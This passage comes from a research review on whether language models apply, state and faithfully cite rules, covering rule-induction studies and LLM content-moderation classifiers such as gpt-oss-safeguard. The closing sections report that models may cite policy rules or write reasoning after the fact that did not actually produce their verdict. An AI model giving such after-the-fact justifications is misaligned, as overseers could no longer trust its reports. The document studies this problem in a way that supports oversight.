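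Each question's weights form a map of where in the brain that topic should affect the response. To test the maps, Singh and colleagues used generative causal testing on S02, with two hours of stories in which each paragraph emphasized one question. The correlation between the measured responses and the weights was positive for 33 of the 35 questions but averaged only 0.16. In the 1% of voxels that the model predicted best, the correlation averaged 0.43 and was significant for 8 of the 35 questions.

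This directly measures how well a map built from correlational data predicts the result of an experiment. Noise in the new scans lowers the figure, so the maps are probably better than 0.16 suggests. Even so, a high weight is a reason to test a voxel but doesn't establish what the voxel responds to. When several questions tend to get the same answer, as questions about places and physical settings do, the regression can divide the weight among them in many ways without changing its predictions much.

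### Correlated concepts, few people, short phrases

A new scan is stronger evidence because the researchers choose the text, so the response can't be a leftover pattern in the original podcasts. The signal also rose after the key phrases in the stories and peaked about six seconds later, as expected if the words caused it.

However, the researchers control the paragraph, not each concept in it. A paragraph about food preparation also mentions kitchens, hands and probably a family. One voxel's explanation was "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues doubt that any patch of cortex is specific to birthdays and suspect the voxel responds to social gatherings. Testing this would require a story with parties but no birthdays. They took a step toward this by writing paragraphs that combined two unrelated explanations. These generally activated both voxels, so the explanations don't depend on one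 particular setting. Research on vision has the same problem. Torralba, Irani and Rott Shaham argue in *From Activation to Causality* that a brain region may respond to a concept because of cues that accompany it, and their system creates controlled images to test for this.

The tests involved few people, with three for the single voxels, two for the prefrontal regions and one for the maps of the 35 questions. Each person's result is a complete experiment, so three people amount to three replications, but they can't show how common a pattern is in the population. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts* describes an encoding model trained on scans of 720 people. The model's predictions matched the average response better than most individual scans did. Researchers might use such a model to find explanations that hold for more people, but its predictions would still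 need testing with new scans.

Finally, a short phrase may not be enough to describe a voxel. Antonello and colleagues compared the full encoding models with models that used the single best question for each voxel. The average correlation was 0.104 for the full models and 0.056 for the single questions, and the full model did better in 79% of voxels. When they tried to drive individual voxels with two different explanations each, usually only one worked, perhaps because SASC summarizes only the word sequences with the strongest predictions, which may rarely include a voxel's second topic.

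## Whether language models apply the rules they propose

QA-Emb's prediction scores stayed almost the same when a smaller model changed more than 10% of the answers, so a good score is weak evidence that a model answered the questions correctly. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested rule application directly. GPT-4 proposed rules, then either a program or GPT-4 itself applied the same rules to new examples.

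### GPT-4 proposes and a program checks

GPT-4 reads a few input-output pairs and writes five candidate rules. A program applies each rule to those pairs, and the method keeps the rule that gets the most right. GPT-4 then reads the pairs this rule got wrong, with both the wrong and correct outputs, and writes five new rules. The search ends when a rule fits every pair or after three rounds.

Qiu and colleagues tested this on four collections of tasks, each task with its own hidden rule. In ACRE, some objects switch on a light. The rule is a list such as "blue rubber sphere: on, red metal cube: off", and a program looks up the objects in each new scene. In MiniSCAN, made-up words stand for colors or for operations on them. If "siun" means BLUE and "mcneilt" triples whatever comes before it, then "siun mcneilt" means BLUE BLUE BLUE. Adding a word that doubles what comes before it gives six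 BLUEs. A parser works out the answers.

List Functions contains operations on lists of numbers, such as keeping only the first item, and MiniARC contains changes to a five-by-five grid of colored squares. For both collections, GPT-4 writes its rule in English, a second model call translates the rule into Python, and the computer runs the program.

In each pair of figures in the table, the first is the percentage of held-out examples with the right output, and the second is the percentage of tasks in which every held-out example was right. Under "No written rule", GPT-4 answers directly from the examples.

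| Collection | Held-out examples per task | No written rule | Program applies the rule | GPT-4 applies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 4 | 64.0, 28 | 82.5, 59 | 77.8, 47 |
| MiniSCAN | 10 | 61.7, 0 | 93.3, 85 | 67.6, 0 |
| List Functions | 8 | 65.1, 40 | 71.2, 61 | 65.8, 50 |
| MiniARC | 3 | 33.1, 14 | 18.7, 15 | 10.8, 5 |

When a program applied the written rules, they got more examples right than direct answers did on three of the four collections. Qiu and colleagues suspect that MiniARC is the exception because some of its tasks depend on matching patterns. When GPT-4 applied the rules instead, accuracy fell on all four, and on List Functions the rules were barely more accurate than direct answers.

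On MiniSCAN, the share of fully solved tasks fell from 85% when a parser applied the rules to zero when GPT-4 applied them. This exaggerates the gap, because a task counts as solved only if all ten held-out outputs are right. The parser got 93.3% of individual outputs right and GPT-4 got 67.6%. If GPT-4's errors were independent, it would get all ten right on 0.676¹⁰, or about 2%, of tasks. The parser's errors must have fallen mostly on a few tasks with a wrong rule, because independent errors would have left it with only half of the tasks solved.

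Accuracy on single outputs also puts an upper limit on rule fidelity. When the program's output was right, the rule's answer was right too. Even if all of GPT-4's right answers (67.6% of examples) were on examples the program got right (93.3%), GPT-4 would have matched the rule on only 72% of those. The same calculation gives upper limits of 94% for ACRE, 92% for List Functions and 58% for MiniARC.

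### Does GPT-4 understand its own rules?

People who work out a rule can normally use it on new cases, so Qiu and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 understands rules it can't apply. More elaborate prompts didn't help. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step lowered its accuracy on single MiniSCAN outputs from 67.6% to 65.5%, and a majority vote over five answers left it at 67.5%. Accuracy fell much further when two other models applied the rules in place of the parser, from 29.3% to 3.0% for GPT-3.5 and from 41.2% to 4.0% for Claude 2.

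GPT-4 also tended to patch a failing rule instead of starting again. When its rule to remove the number 2 from a list failed, GPT-4 proposed removing 6 if the list contained it and otherwise removing 2. For one MiniARC grid, it wrote a list of conditions for individual cells. A person recognized Tetris in the same grid and wrote "Slide yellow down, if it completes a row, get rid of the row".

But models may have difficulty carrying out a rule's steps. Qiu and colleagues read the Python programs that GPT-4 had written from English rules and found that the programs often matched the rules. A model that can turn a rule into a working program understands the rule in at least one useful sense.

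People make mistakes on these tasks too, averaging about 80% on MiniSCAN and 45.9% on List Functions in earlier studies, though the setups differed. Qiu and colleagues didn't ask people to apply GPT-4's rules, so the claim that people would apply them better rests on intuition. They don't expect a language model to match a program at symbolic work, but they find the size of the gap surprising.

They acknowledge that their tasks are synthetic and symbolic, which limits what the result means for text classifiers. Deciding whether a hotel review mentions a room number takes one judgment, while a long MiniSCAN command takes a chain of substitutions, and a mistake at any step makes the output wrong. ACRE is the closest of the four to text classification because every answer is one of three labels, and GPT-4 lost less than five points there. But an ACRE rule names its objects, which makes it easier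 to apply than a condition like "the disease is still unstable".

A model that applies rules unreliably can reduce accuracy further when it also chooses the rules, as it does in HypoGeniC. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 check its own candidate rules and apply the one selected. On MiniSCAN, accuracy on single outputs was 46.3%, 21 points lower than with rules the parser chose. On ACRE, it was 70.0%, about eight points lower. On List Functions and MiniARC, it was slightly higher, by 1.6 and 4.3 points, so the effect depends on the task.

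### Tests of rule fidelity

MiniSCAN uses made-up words, about which a model has few prior expectations, so it mostly measures whether the model can apply a rule. With hotel reviews or news reports, a model may be able to apply the rule but still answer from its prior. Researchers can distinguish inability to apply a rule from reliance on the prior by changing the rule, the labels or the executor and seeing how the predictions change. The table uses the rule "Genuine reviews mention a specific room number."

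| Test | Result if the model follows the rule | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the rule, so that invented reviews mention a room number | Every label changes | A model may ignore an implausible rule but follow a sensible one |
| Shuffle the definitions among several labels | The labels move with the definitions | Same as above |
| Rename the labels, for example "cat" for genuine and "dog" for invented | The same reviews stay grouped together | Arbitrary names may be harder to use |
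| Replace the rule with an irrelevant sentence | Accuracy falls | Labeled examples can teach the task without any rule |
| Remove the rule | Accuracy falls | Accuracy also stays the same if the rule agrees with the prior |
| Have another model apply the rule | Accuracy stays about the same | A drop can come from a vague rule or a weak model |
| Have people apply the rule | Accuracy stays about the same | People have priors of their own |

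Earlier sections described the last two tests, with HypoBench's exchange of rules between models and the people who sorted Palworld creatures.

When there are only two labels, researchers can estimate how often a model follows a rule by reversing the rule and measuring the share of texts whose label changes. A model that answers from its prior would give the same label both times. This estimate doesn't require knowing the correct labels. Some labels also change by chance, so it helps to run the original rule twice and count how many do.

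The opening section's table included a rule that is right on 90% of texts and a prior that is right on 92%. A model that follows the rule on 80% of texts had nearly the same accuracy as one that follows it on 20%. Reversing the rule makes it right on only 10% of texts, so the first model scores 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.92 = 26.4%, and the second scores 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.92 = 75.6%.

### Misleading instructions and codebooks

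Webson and Pavlick ran several of these tests on real text in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 prompts, some with the right question ("Are we justified in saying that…"), some with a wrong one, such as whether the text was sports news, some with an irrelevant remark about cooking fish stock, and some with no instruction.

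In most of the experiments, a model was trained on between 4 and 256 labeled examples that all used the same prompt, and prompts were compared by how quickly accuracy rose. Every model learned as fast when the prompt contained an irrelevant remark as when it contained the right question. The same was true of GPT-3, which got 16 examples in its prompt instead of training. The labeled examples reveal the task whatever the instruction is, which weakens the evidence that the models ignore instructions.

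The test without examples avoids that problem. Most of the models did little better than guessing on it, but T0++, a model trained on many written instructions, did well enough for its scores on different prompts to be compared. It was the only model whose accuracy differed significantly between all the kinds of prompt. Yet it scored 78% with the prompt "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a question that suited the task. All of the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the prompt would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. If T0++ had followed it on a fifth of the pairs and answered the rest as usual, it would have scored about 73%.

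In Webson and Pavlick's experiments, label names mattered much more than the instruction. When they trained ALBERT, a small model, on 32 examples with the meanings of "yes" and "no" swapped, its median accuracy was 22.2 points lower than with the normal meanings. When "cat" and "dog" replaced "yes" and "no", models given a proper question often struggled to reach 60% accuracy after 64 examples. In one comparison, T0 learned faster from a misleading question with normal labels than from a proper question with "cat" and "dog".

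Webson and Pavlick conclude that the models did not ignore the prompts altogether, because misleading or missing instructions generally slowed learning. They think the prompt may steer a model toward certain features of the examples without working as an instruction.

Political scientists write their rules as codebooks, which define each label for the people who sort the texts. Shuffling the definitions among the labels is similar to swapping label names. In the shuffling test described in the opening section, Mistral-7B followed the label names far more often than the definitions. Like Webson and Pavlick's results, this suggests that when a rule conflicts with a familiar label name, a model may follow the name. A researcher could reduce the risk by giving the labels neutral names, though the "cat" and "dog" results suggest that this may reduce accuracy. Websites that give a model a written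 content policy face the same problem.

An incomplete definition in the codebook can bias the results even when the labeling is nearly perfect, as in Halterman and Keith's simulation.

### Rules that a model uses but can't state

The opposite gap occurs when a model labels texts correctly but can't state the rule. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces a dataset built from 29 kinds of simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" or "contains a digit". Each input is a string of five words or digits. A model sees 64 labeled strings and labels a new one. In separate prompts with the same kind of examples, it picks the rule from two options or states it in its own words.

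A model could label ordinary strings correctly while using a slightly different rule, so the researchers also altered some strings, for example by changing "paris" to "parisian". They accepted a stated rule if it matched the planted one or if it described the model's own labels on a wide range of strings. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the three rules that each model classified best.

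| Model | Labels ordinary strings | Labels altered strings | Picks the rule from two | States the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 71.9 |
| GPT-3 | 99.0 | 89.8 | 44.8 | 7.3 |
| Curie, a smaller GPT-3 | 93.8 | 76.1 | 43.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-3 labeled examples almost as well as GPT-4, but it picked the right rule no more often than chance and rarely stated it. GPT-4 had also been tuned to follow instructions, which may explain part of the difference.

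Sherburn and colleagues trained GPT-3 on ordinary and altered strings until it labeled both kinds with more than 90% accuracy on ten rules. When they asked it to state those rules, it got none right in 200 attempts. They then trained it on correct statements of nine of the rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still never correctly stated seven of the ten, and its accuracy passed 15% on only one.

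The trained model may not have learned exactly the planted rules. When the researchers left one kind of alteration out of training, accuracy on that kind stayed above 90% for as few as three of the ten rules. Imperfect learning can't fully explain the zeros, though, because the researchers would also have accepted a different rule that described the model's behavior.

GPT-4's 72% is also hard to interpret because a model can read the labeled examples and write the likeliest rule without any access to how it labels new strings. A correct rule therefore doesn't prove that the model is describing its own process. Training can work better on other kinds of self-description. In the 2026 study by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B learned to predict how its answers would change if a hint were removed, although that task didn't require it to state a rule.

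Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, found a different mismatch in GPT-4. They adapted a psychology experiment in which people learn what a made-up word such as "wudsy" means from labeled sets of objects that differ in size, color and shape. In 34 of the rules, the label depends only on the object's own features, as in "blue or small". In the other 78, it depends on the rest of the set, as in "same color as another object". GPT-4 wrote down its current rule before labeling each new set, and the researchers converted its rules into code to check them.

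| | Rules about the object alone | Rules about the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels agree with its stated rule | 96.3% | 95.5% (sample of 16 rules) |
| Final stated rule is equivalent to the true one | 44.1% | 0% |
| Late labels right, when it states a rule first | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| Late labels right, when it only labels | 98.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4 applied its rules consistently, but the rules were often wrong. When the true rule was "one of the smallest", it wrote a chain of sizes and shapes, beginning with "large or medium triangle", that fit only 35% of the known labels. GPT-4 wrote each rule before the labels, so the 96.3% measures how well it applies a rule it has just written. It did much better here than on MiniSCAN, probably because checking one object's size, color and shape takes few steps.

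The last two rows of the table are more relevant to unstated rules. GPT-4 lost about five points in both groups when it had to write a rule first. Loo and colleagues ran it once per list, so part of the drop may be due to chance. The drop could also mean that GPT-4 picks up patterns in the examples that it doesn't include in its written rule.

### Stating a rule and using it in a game

Most of these results come from GPT-4 or older models. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones with HERO'S JOURNEY, a text adventure game in which the player has to work out a hidden rule from accounts of earlier players. In one task, a guardian's class and role each add to the size of the weapon needed to defeat it. If "ranger" adds 2 and "berserker" adds 1, only a size-3 weapon can defeat a guardian that is both. The player has to travel to the armory, buy the weapon, travel to the guardian and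 fight it.

Four tasks have a hidden rule about which item to get, and four have a hidden rule about an extra step, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon. The accounts always contain enough information to work out the rule, but four of them are misleading and follow no pattern.

The play score is the success rate multiplied by efficiency. Efficiency is (n/t − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of attempts needed to try every option and t is the number the player used. With five options, success on the first attempt gives 1, on the second 0.375, on the third 0.17 and on the fifth 0. (The paper's own example gives 0.42 for the third attempt, which doesn't match its formula.)

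In a separate prompt, the model describes the rule, and another model grades the description. The graders agreed with two human raters about as closely as the raters agreed with each other. The table shows scores on a scale from 0 to 1 for three of the six models and for people, averaged over the four tasks of each kind.

| Player | Item rules, play | Item rules, stated | Step rules, play | Step rules, stated |
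|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

On item rules, the two OpenAI models played about as well as people but described the rules much less accurately. Some of their success may have come from copying weapons mentioned in the accounts. If the accounts mention only a few, a player who picks one of them at random has a fair chance of being right. In the task where a guardian's class decides whether its role determines the weapon's size or its color, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.35 in play and zero for its description. As Zheng and colleagues added more accounts, scores on this task rose and fell with the chance that such a guess would be right.

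Elsewhere, the models did seem to use the rules. On most tasks, scores rose until the accounts contained enough information to identify the rule, and doubling the number of accounts after that made little difference. Across all models and tasks, better descriptions also correlated with better play (0.54).

To separate finding a rule from acting on it, Zheng and colleagues asked two of the models to give the right item or steps in a single answer. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on these questions was 0.10 higher than its game score on item rules and 0.27 higher on step rules. Only the game gives partial credit for later attempts, which favors the game score, so the gap probably reflects trouble carrying out answers the model could give. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, showed the same gap on item rules, but on step rules it did better in the game, where it could learn from failed attempts.

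The method from Qiu and colleagues, which revises a rule using the examples it gets wrong, still helps some of these models. It raised Qwen's play score from 0.42 to 0.87 on the task where class sets a weapon's size and role sets its color. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.93 on that task without the method, and people averaged 0.75. Neither model gained reliably on step rules. On the task where class decides the extra step and role decides when to do it, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.12 and people scored 0.57.

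The application gap therefore seems to have mostly closed for rules that take one lookup per feature, but it remains wide when the rule changes the order of several actions. HERO'S JOURNEY uses different tasks from the 2023 study, so the sizes of the two gaps are not directly comparable. The human scores come from only seven people. The models were limited to 512 output tokens, fewer than 400 words. If that limit covered their reasoning, it would have cut short models that normally reason at length, and their scores would understate their ability.

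## Content policies applied by language models as moderation classifiers

Most of the rules in the earlier sections came from a model that had been given labeled data. The rules in a website's content policy come from the people who run the site, who decide what users may post. They can change these rules, and nobody has to infer them from data. The hard part is applying them to millions of posts, and for years the classifiers used for this did not take the policy as input.

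### From thousands of labels to the policy text

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to build a moderation classifier. Experts turn the policy into guidelines, annotators use them to label thousands of posts, and engineers train a classifier on the labels. The classifier has to infer the policy from what the forbidden posts have in common. If the policy changes, the labels go out of date, and relabeling the posts is often impractical.

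The labels are also slow to produce. According to Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, policy makers at Meta label a few hundred posts and spend about two months training expert reviewers, who then produce a few hundred labels a week that often need correcting. Collecting a few thousand good labels usually takes several months.

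In policy-as-prompt moderation, a language model reads a prompt containing the policy and one post, then returns a verdict, without being trained on posts labeled under that policy. Changing the policy means editing the text. But Palla and colleagues point out that one annotator's mistake has little effect in a training set with thousands of correct labels, whereas a vague sentence in a prompt affects every post it covers.

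Real content policies are long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's.

### One post and one policy

OpenAI and ROOST, an organization that makes open-source safety tools, wrote a sample spam policy for OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*. The policy defines spam as "unsolicited, repetitive, deceptive, or low-value promotional content" and has four classes.

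| Class | What it covers | One of its examples | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP0 | Allowed posts, including some that only look like spam | A welcome guide for a new subscriber | Valid |
| SP2 | Unsolicited promotion without deception | An invitation to look at the sender's course | Invalid |
| SP3 | Aggressive tactics, such as repetition or misleading claims | A guarantee of 10,000 new followers overnight | Invalid |
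| SP4 | Fraud | A request for the password to a "locked" account | Invalid, and escalate |

Suppose a baker replies to a stranger's photo of a loaf with "My sourdough course is half price today, link in my profile." This is unsolicited promotion under the policy because the stranger didn't ask for it and has no relationship with the baker. One exception in SP0 allows a single promotion that suits the context, as this one suits a photo of bread. But the exception's example is a message to a subscriber, and the stranger hasn't subscribed. The closest match is the course advertisement in SP2, and nothing in the reply is repetitive or fraudulent, so the verdict is SP2, invalid.

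If the photo belonged to one of the baker's subscribers, the same words would probably be SP0. A model that sees only the reply's text can't tell the two cases apart. Majumdar and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study, which judged each post without the surrounding conversation.

The policy also has a gap. It tells the model to lower the severity by one step and ask for clarification in unclear cases, but there is no SP1 below SP2. A person would probably choose SP0. A model might do the same, keep SP2 or make up an SP1. Someone who notices the gap can fix it by adding a line to the policy, but a trained classifier has no written rules to edit.

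The guide recommends writing policies with definitions, criteria and short examples of borderline cases, avoiding words like "usually", and stating which rule applies when two conflict. In early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best, although the model could still give reasonable answers with policies of about 10,000. At roughly four tokens for every three words, Bluesky's policy is around 4,000 tokens and Meta's around 35,000. OpenAI suggests compressing long policies to a few hundred tokens per category.

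### Using disagreements to rewrite the policy

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes how GPT-4 can help improve a content policy before anyone relies on the model's labels. Policy experts label a small set of posts. GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same posts without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 to explain its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy and clarify the text. They repeat this until they are satisfied with the policy. OpenAI claims that this process cuts the time needed to change a policy from months to hours.

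The loop resembles HypoGeniC's, except that here people write the rules. As with the rules in HypoBench, the final wording may work better for the model that helped choose it than for others. Having a different model, or people who know only the written policy, label new posts would test this.

The Decoder reported that GPT-4 labeled content about as well as lightly trained people, and that well-trained moderators did better than GPT-4 in every area OpenAI tested, often by a small margin. OpenAI also suggests training a much smaller model on GPT-4's labels to handle large volumes. The smaller model would be an ordinary classifier, so later edits to the policy text would not affect it.

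### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released two models that anyone can download and run, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Each takes a policy and a piece of text, reasons about them and returns a verdict in the format the policy specifies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the models follow the approach of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by having a model label content under given policies and rewarding it when its verdict matched an expert's.

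The table shows results, in percent, from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the first column, the prompt contained several policies, and an answer counted as correct only if the verdict was right for all of them. The other two columns show F1 scores on public datasets.

| Model | Several policies at once | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | ToxicChat |
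|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, before the extra training | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The scores in the first column are lower than the accuracy on a single policy would be. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right about 86% of the time on each policy would be right on all five 46% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy on a single one is unknown.

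The extra training added 12 to 14 points on the test with several policies and only 2.5 to 4 points on the public datasets. Models without the extra training already scored 76% to 80% on the public data, probably because they could recognize hateful or sexual content without reading a policy. The test with several policies is therefore a better measure of how well a model follows a written policy. But OpenAI wrote those policies and its experts supplied the labels. If the training used similar policies, part of the gain could come from familiarity with OpenAI's views, and a forum's rule against discussing cheats in a video game would be a fairer test.

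OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than these models, and that the models are too slow and need too much computing power to run on all content. To reduce the computing power Safety Reasoner uses, OpenAI has small, fast classifiers pick out the content worth checking. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the total computing power in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

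In March 2026, OpenAI followed up with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), a set of ready-made policies for the same models. The policy on dangerous activities uses examples to mark the boundary of a violation. "Where can I buy Benadryl?" is allowed, but adding "to try the challenge" makes it a violation, because the challenge involves taking an overdose.

Most documented use is either inside AI companies or covers only part of a platform's moderation. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner to check the output of its image and video generators, and as one of the safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Discord, a chat platform, took part in early testing of gpt-oss-safeguard, but that doesn't establish that it moderates with the model. Bluesky uses a commercial classifier called Hive for six of its nine main labels and human moderators for the other three. ROOST's rules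 engine, Osprey, can call gpt-oss-safeguard, but the guide recommends this only for cases that simple rules can't settle.

### Training a model to apply a policy

Liu and colleagues at Meta studied the kind of training that OpenAI describes only briefly. They used three of Meta's own moderation tasks and small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The prompt contains the policy, the content and a list of steps. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets a reward R. The training makes an answer more or less likely in proportion to

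A = (R − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If six of eight answers are right and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each right answer gets 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns nothing from that post.

This may explain one of their results. They collected 677 labeled examples for one task and had the model answer each one six times. Training on the 61 examples where its answers disagreed gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all 677 and 0.79 for the examples it always got right. (The paper's counts of the three kinds of example add up to 703, so the sizes are approximate.) Finding disagreements requires no labels, so a team could have experts label only the posts where the model's answers disagree.

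Across the three tasks, training on a few hundred examples often matched or beat ordinary training on tens of thousands. Some of this saving in labels requires more computation. On one task, with the threshold set so that 90% of its flags were correct, the model found 17% of the violations with eight answers per prompt and 65% with 64.

Rewarding only the right verdict shrank the model's explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until it was giving little more than the label. Liu and colleagues therefore added rewards for the format, the length and the quality of the reasoning, which another model graded against a checklist. With all four rewards, F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.61 for one model and from 0.47 to 0.60 for another, though the margins of error overlapped.

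Reasoning also makes a model's confidence hard to use. A platform may want to remove posts that are at least 95% likely to break a rule and send doubtful ones to a person. But after a model has reasoned to a verdict, the probability it gives for a violation is nearly always close to 0 or 1. Liu and colleagues sample several lines of reasoning and average the resulting probabilities. If four samples give violation probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.02, the average is 0.74, and the post goes to a person.

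### Written instructions against examples

Majumdar and colleagues compared the two ways of telling a model what a platform forbids, using 4,000 Bluesky posts with text and images. The posts came in four sets of 1,000: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labeled as harmful, unlabeled posts that closely resembled the labeled ones, and posts from verified organizations. Two of the researchers judged every post by Bluesky's policy, and a third settled disagreements.

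The written instructions consisted of label definitions (242 words), the reasons behind the policy (1,574 words), and detailed rules with exceptions (1,198 words). Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the detailed rules came from Hive. In the other condition, the model saw the label definitions along with ten posts that Bluesky had given each label and ten safe posts. The model did best when the example posts were typical of their label.

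Only 2.7% of the random posts were harmful. The published scores for that set are consistent with 24 harmful posts, and the table shows how many flagged posts those scores imply.

| Classifier | Instructions: flagged, correct | F1 | Examples: flagged, correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 29, 16 | 0.60 | 30, 16 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | 38, 16 | 0.52 | 70, 22 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 | 45, 14 | 0.41 | 77, 21 | 0.42 |
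| Bluesky's own system | 3, 3 | 0.22 | – | – |

The two methods have similar F1 scores but make different mistakes. With examples, Gemma found six more harmful posts and wrongly flagged 26 more harmless ones. That might suit a platform where people review every flag, but probably not one that removes posts automatically. The test included few harmful posts, so finding one more or one fewer changes recall by four points.

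Majumdar and colleagues emphasize that the best model's F1 is nearly triple that of Bluesky's system. But Gemini wrongly flagged 13 of the random posts, while Bluesky's system wrongly flagged none. F1 weights missed posts and wrongful flags about equally, which may not match Bluesky's priorities. The researchers were not professional moderators, so their judgments are only one reading of the policy.

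The posts that Bluesky had already labeled can't show which method is better, because 84% of them were harmful. A classifier that flags every post would get an F1 of 0.91, and the models got 0.91 to 0.93.

The main advantages of instructions are speed, cost and reliability. Examples made Gemma about 6.5 times slower, because each prompt contained a hundred posts, many with images. They made Gemini 2.7 times as expensive to run and multiplied the cost of GPT-5.6 by 32. Several weaker open models handled instructions better than examples. The examples also pass on Bluesky's labeling mistakes, since the researchers judged 16% of the posts it had labeled to be harmless.

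Choosing the examples most similar to the new post gave much worse results, although a similar method had helped Mishra and colleagues with political texts. This is probably because Bluesky had flagged nearly all of the retrieved posts. A harmless post then appeared next to dozens of similar harmful ones, and the models flagged too many posts, often as "rude".

### When the policy changes

With only the label definitions, the models flagged far more random posts than the researchers did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. Yet 95% to 96% of each model's verdicts stayed the same regardless of how much policy text it received, because most posts are easy to classify and the policy matters for the few harder ones.

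Changing a policy's wording or format without changing its meaning can also affect how accurately a model applies it. Palla and colleagues at Spotify had GPT-4o mini classify 2,115 playlist requests, which moderators had already labeled, under six versions of the same policy. The model was most accurate with a version that had headings and bullet points and least accurate with a wordy one. Accuracy also changed depending on whether the policy was in plain text, XML, YAML or JSON. Palla and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that moving the relevant information within a long prompt can hurt a model's performance.

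Two of the prompt versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter wording, had nearly identical accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%), but they gave different verdicts on some requests, and their accuracy differed by category. Two prompts that are each wrong on 21% of requests could disagree on as many as 42%. A platform that tracks only overall accuracy would miss these differences, and some users would have requests blocked because of a change in punctuation.

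A classifier's verdicts should change when the meaning of its policy changes. The closest evidence in the Bluesky study comes from Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on its own list of harms. Its F1 on random posts was 0.14 with that list in the prompt and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy instead. Llama 4, the general model it came from, reached 0.44 with Bluesky's policy. Training on one fixed policy seems to have strengthened Llama Guard 4's prior, so its verdicts adjusted only partly to a new policy.

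Shieldstral, a 2026 model trained to accept any policy, flagged 34% of a random sample of posts under Bluesky's policy, compared with 10% for the general model it was built on. It missed very few violations, but 93% of its flags were wrong.

Neither result shows what happens when a platform edits one clause of its policy. Majumdar and colleagues call the effect of policy changes an open question, even though quick edits are the method's main selling point. The tests of rule fidelity in the previous section would help answer it. For instance, a researcher could add an exception for people who promote their own courses, then count how many verdicts change on posts the exception covers and on posts it doesn't.

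### What a quoted rule proves

A model can cite the rule behind its verdict, and the guide for gpt-oss-safeguard recommends asking for rule numbers and a short reason. For the baker's reply, the model might return "invalid", the rule number SP2.a, and a sentence explaining that the reply is unsolicited promotion. With the rule number, a program can check that the rule exists and the baker can argue that it doesn't apply.

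But the quotation doesn't prove that the rule led to the verdict. A model that flags anything resembling an advertisement could cite SP2.a afterward, and the guide tells users to ask the model to decide and then justify. The model does reason before it answers, but OpenAI warns in its technical report that this reasoning can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. Liu and colleagues saw their trained models write well-organized reasons that supported the correct label but weren't grounded in the policy.

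Majumdar and colleagues asked models to quote the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their verdicts. Of the policy's 177 rules, Gemma never cited 50.3%, Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%, and neither cited 40.1%. Some of the uncited rules could still have affected the verdicts by helping a model rule something out, and others cover situations that may not have come up.

When Gemma and Qwen gave the same label, they cited the rules with similar frequency (rank correlation 0.82). When their labels differed, the correlation fell to 0.58. For a post that insulted Christ in crude language, Gemma chose "intolerance" because of the target, and Qwen chose "rude" because of the wording. Majumdar and colleagues interpret such cases as different readings of the same policy. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if each model chose a label first and then quoted the matching rule, since a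 model that answers "rude" will naturally cite the definition of "rude".

Deleting or reversing the cited rule would distinguish between these explanations. If the baker's reply is still labeled invalid after someone adds an explicit exception for it, the cited rule, SP2.a, did not determine the label.

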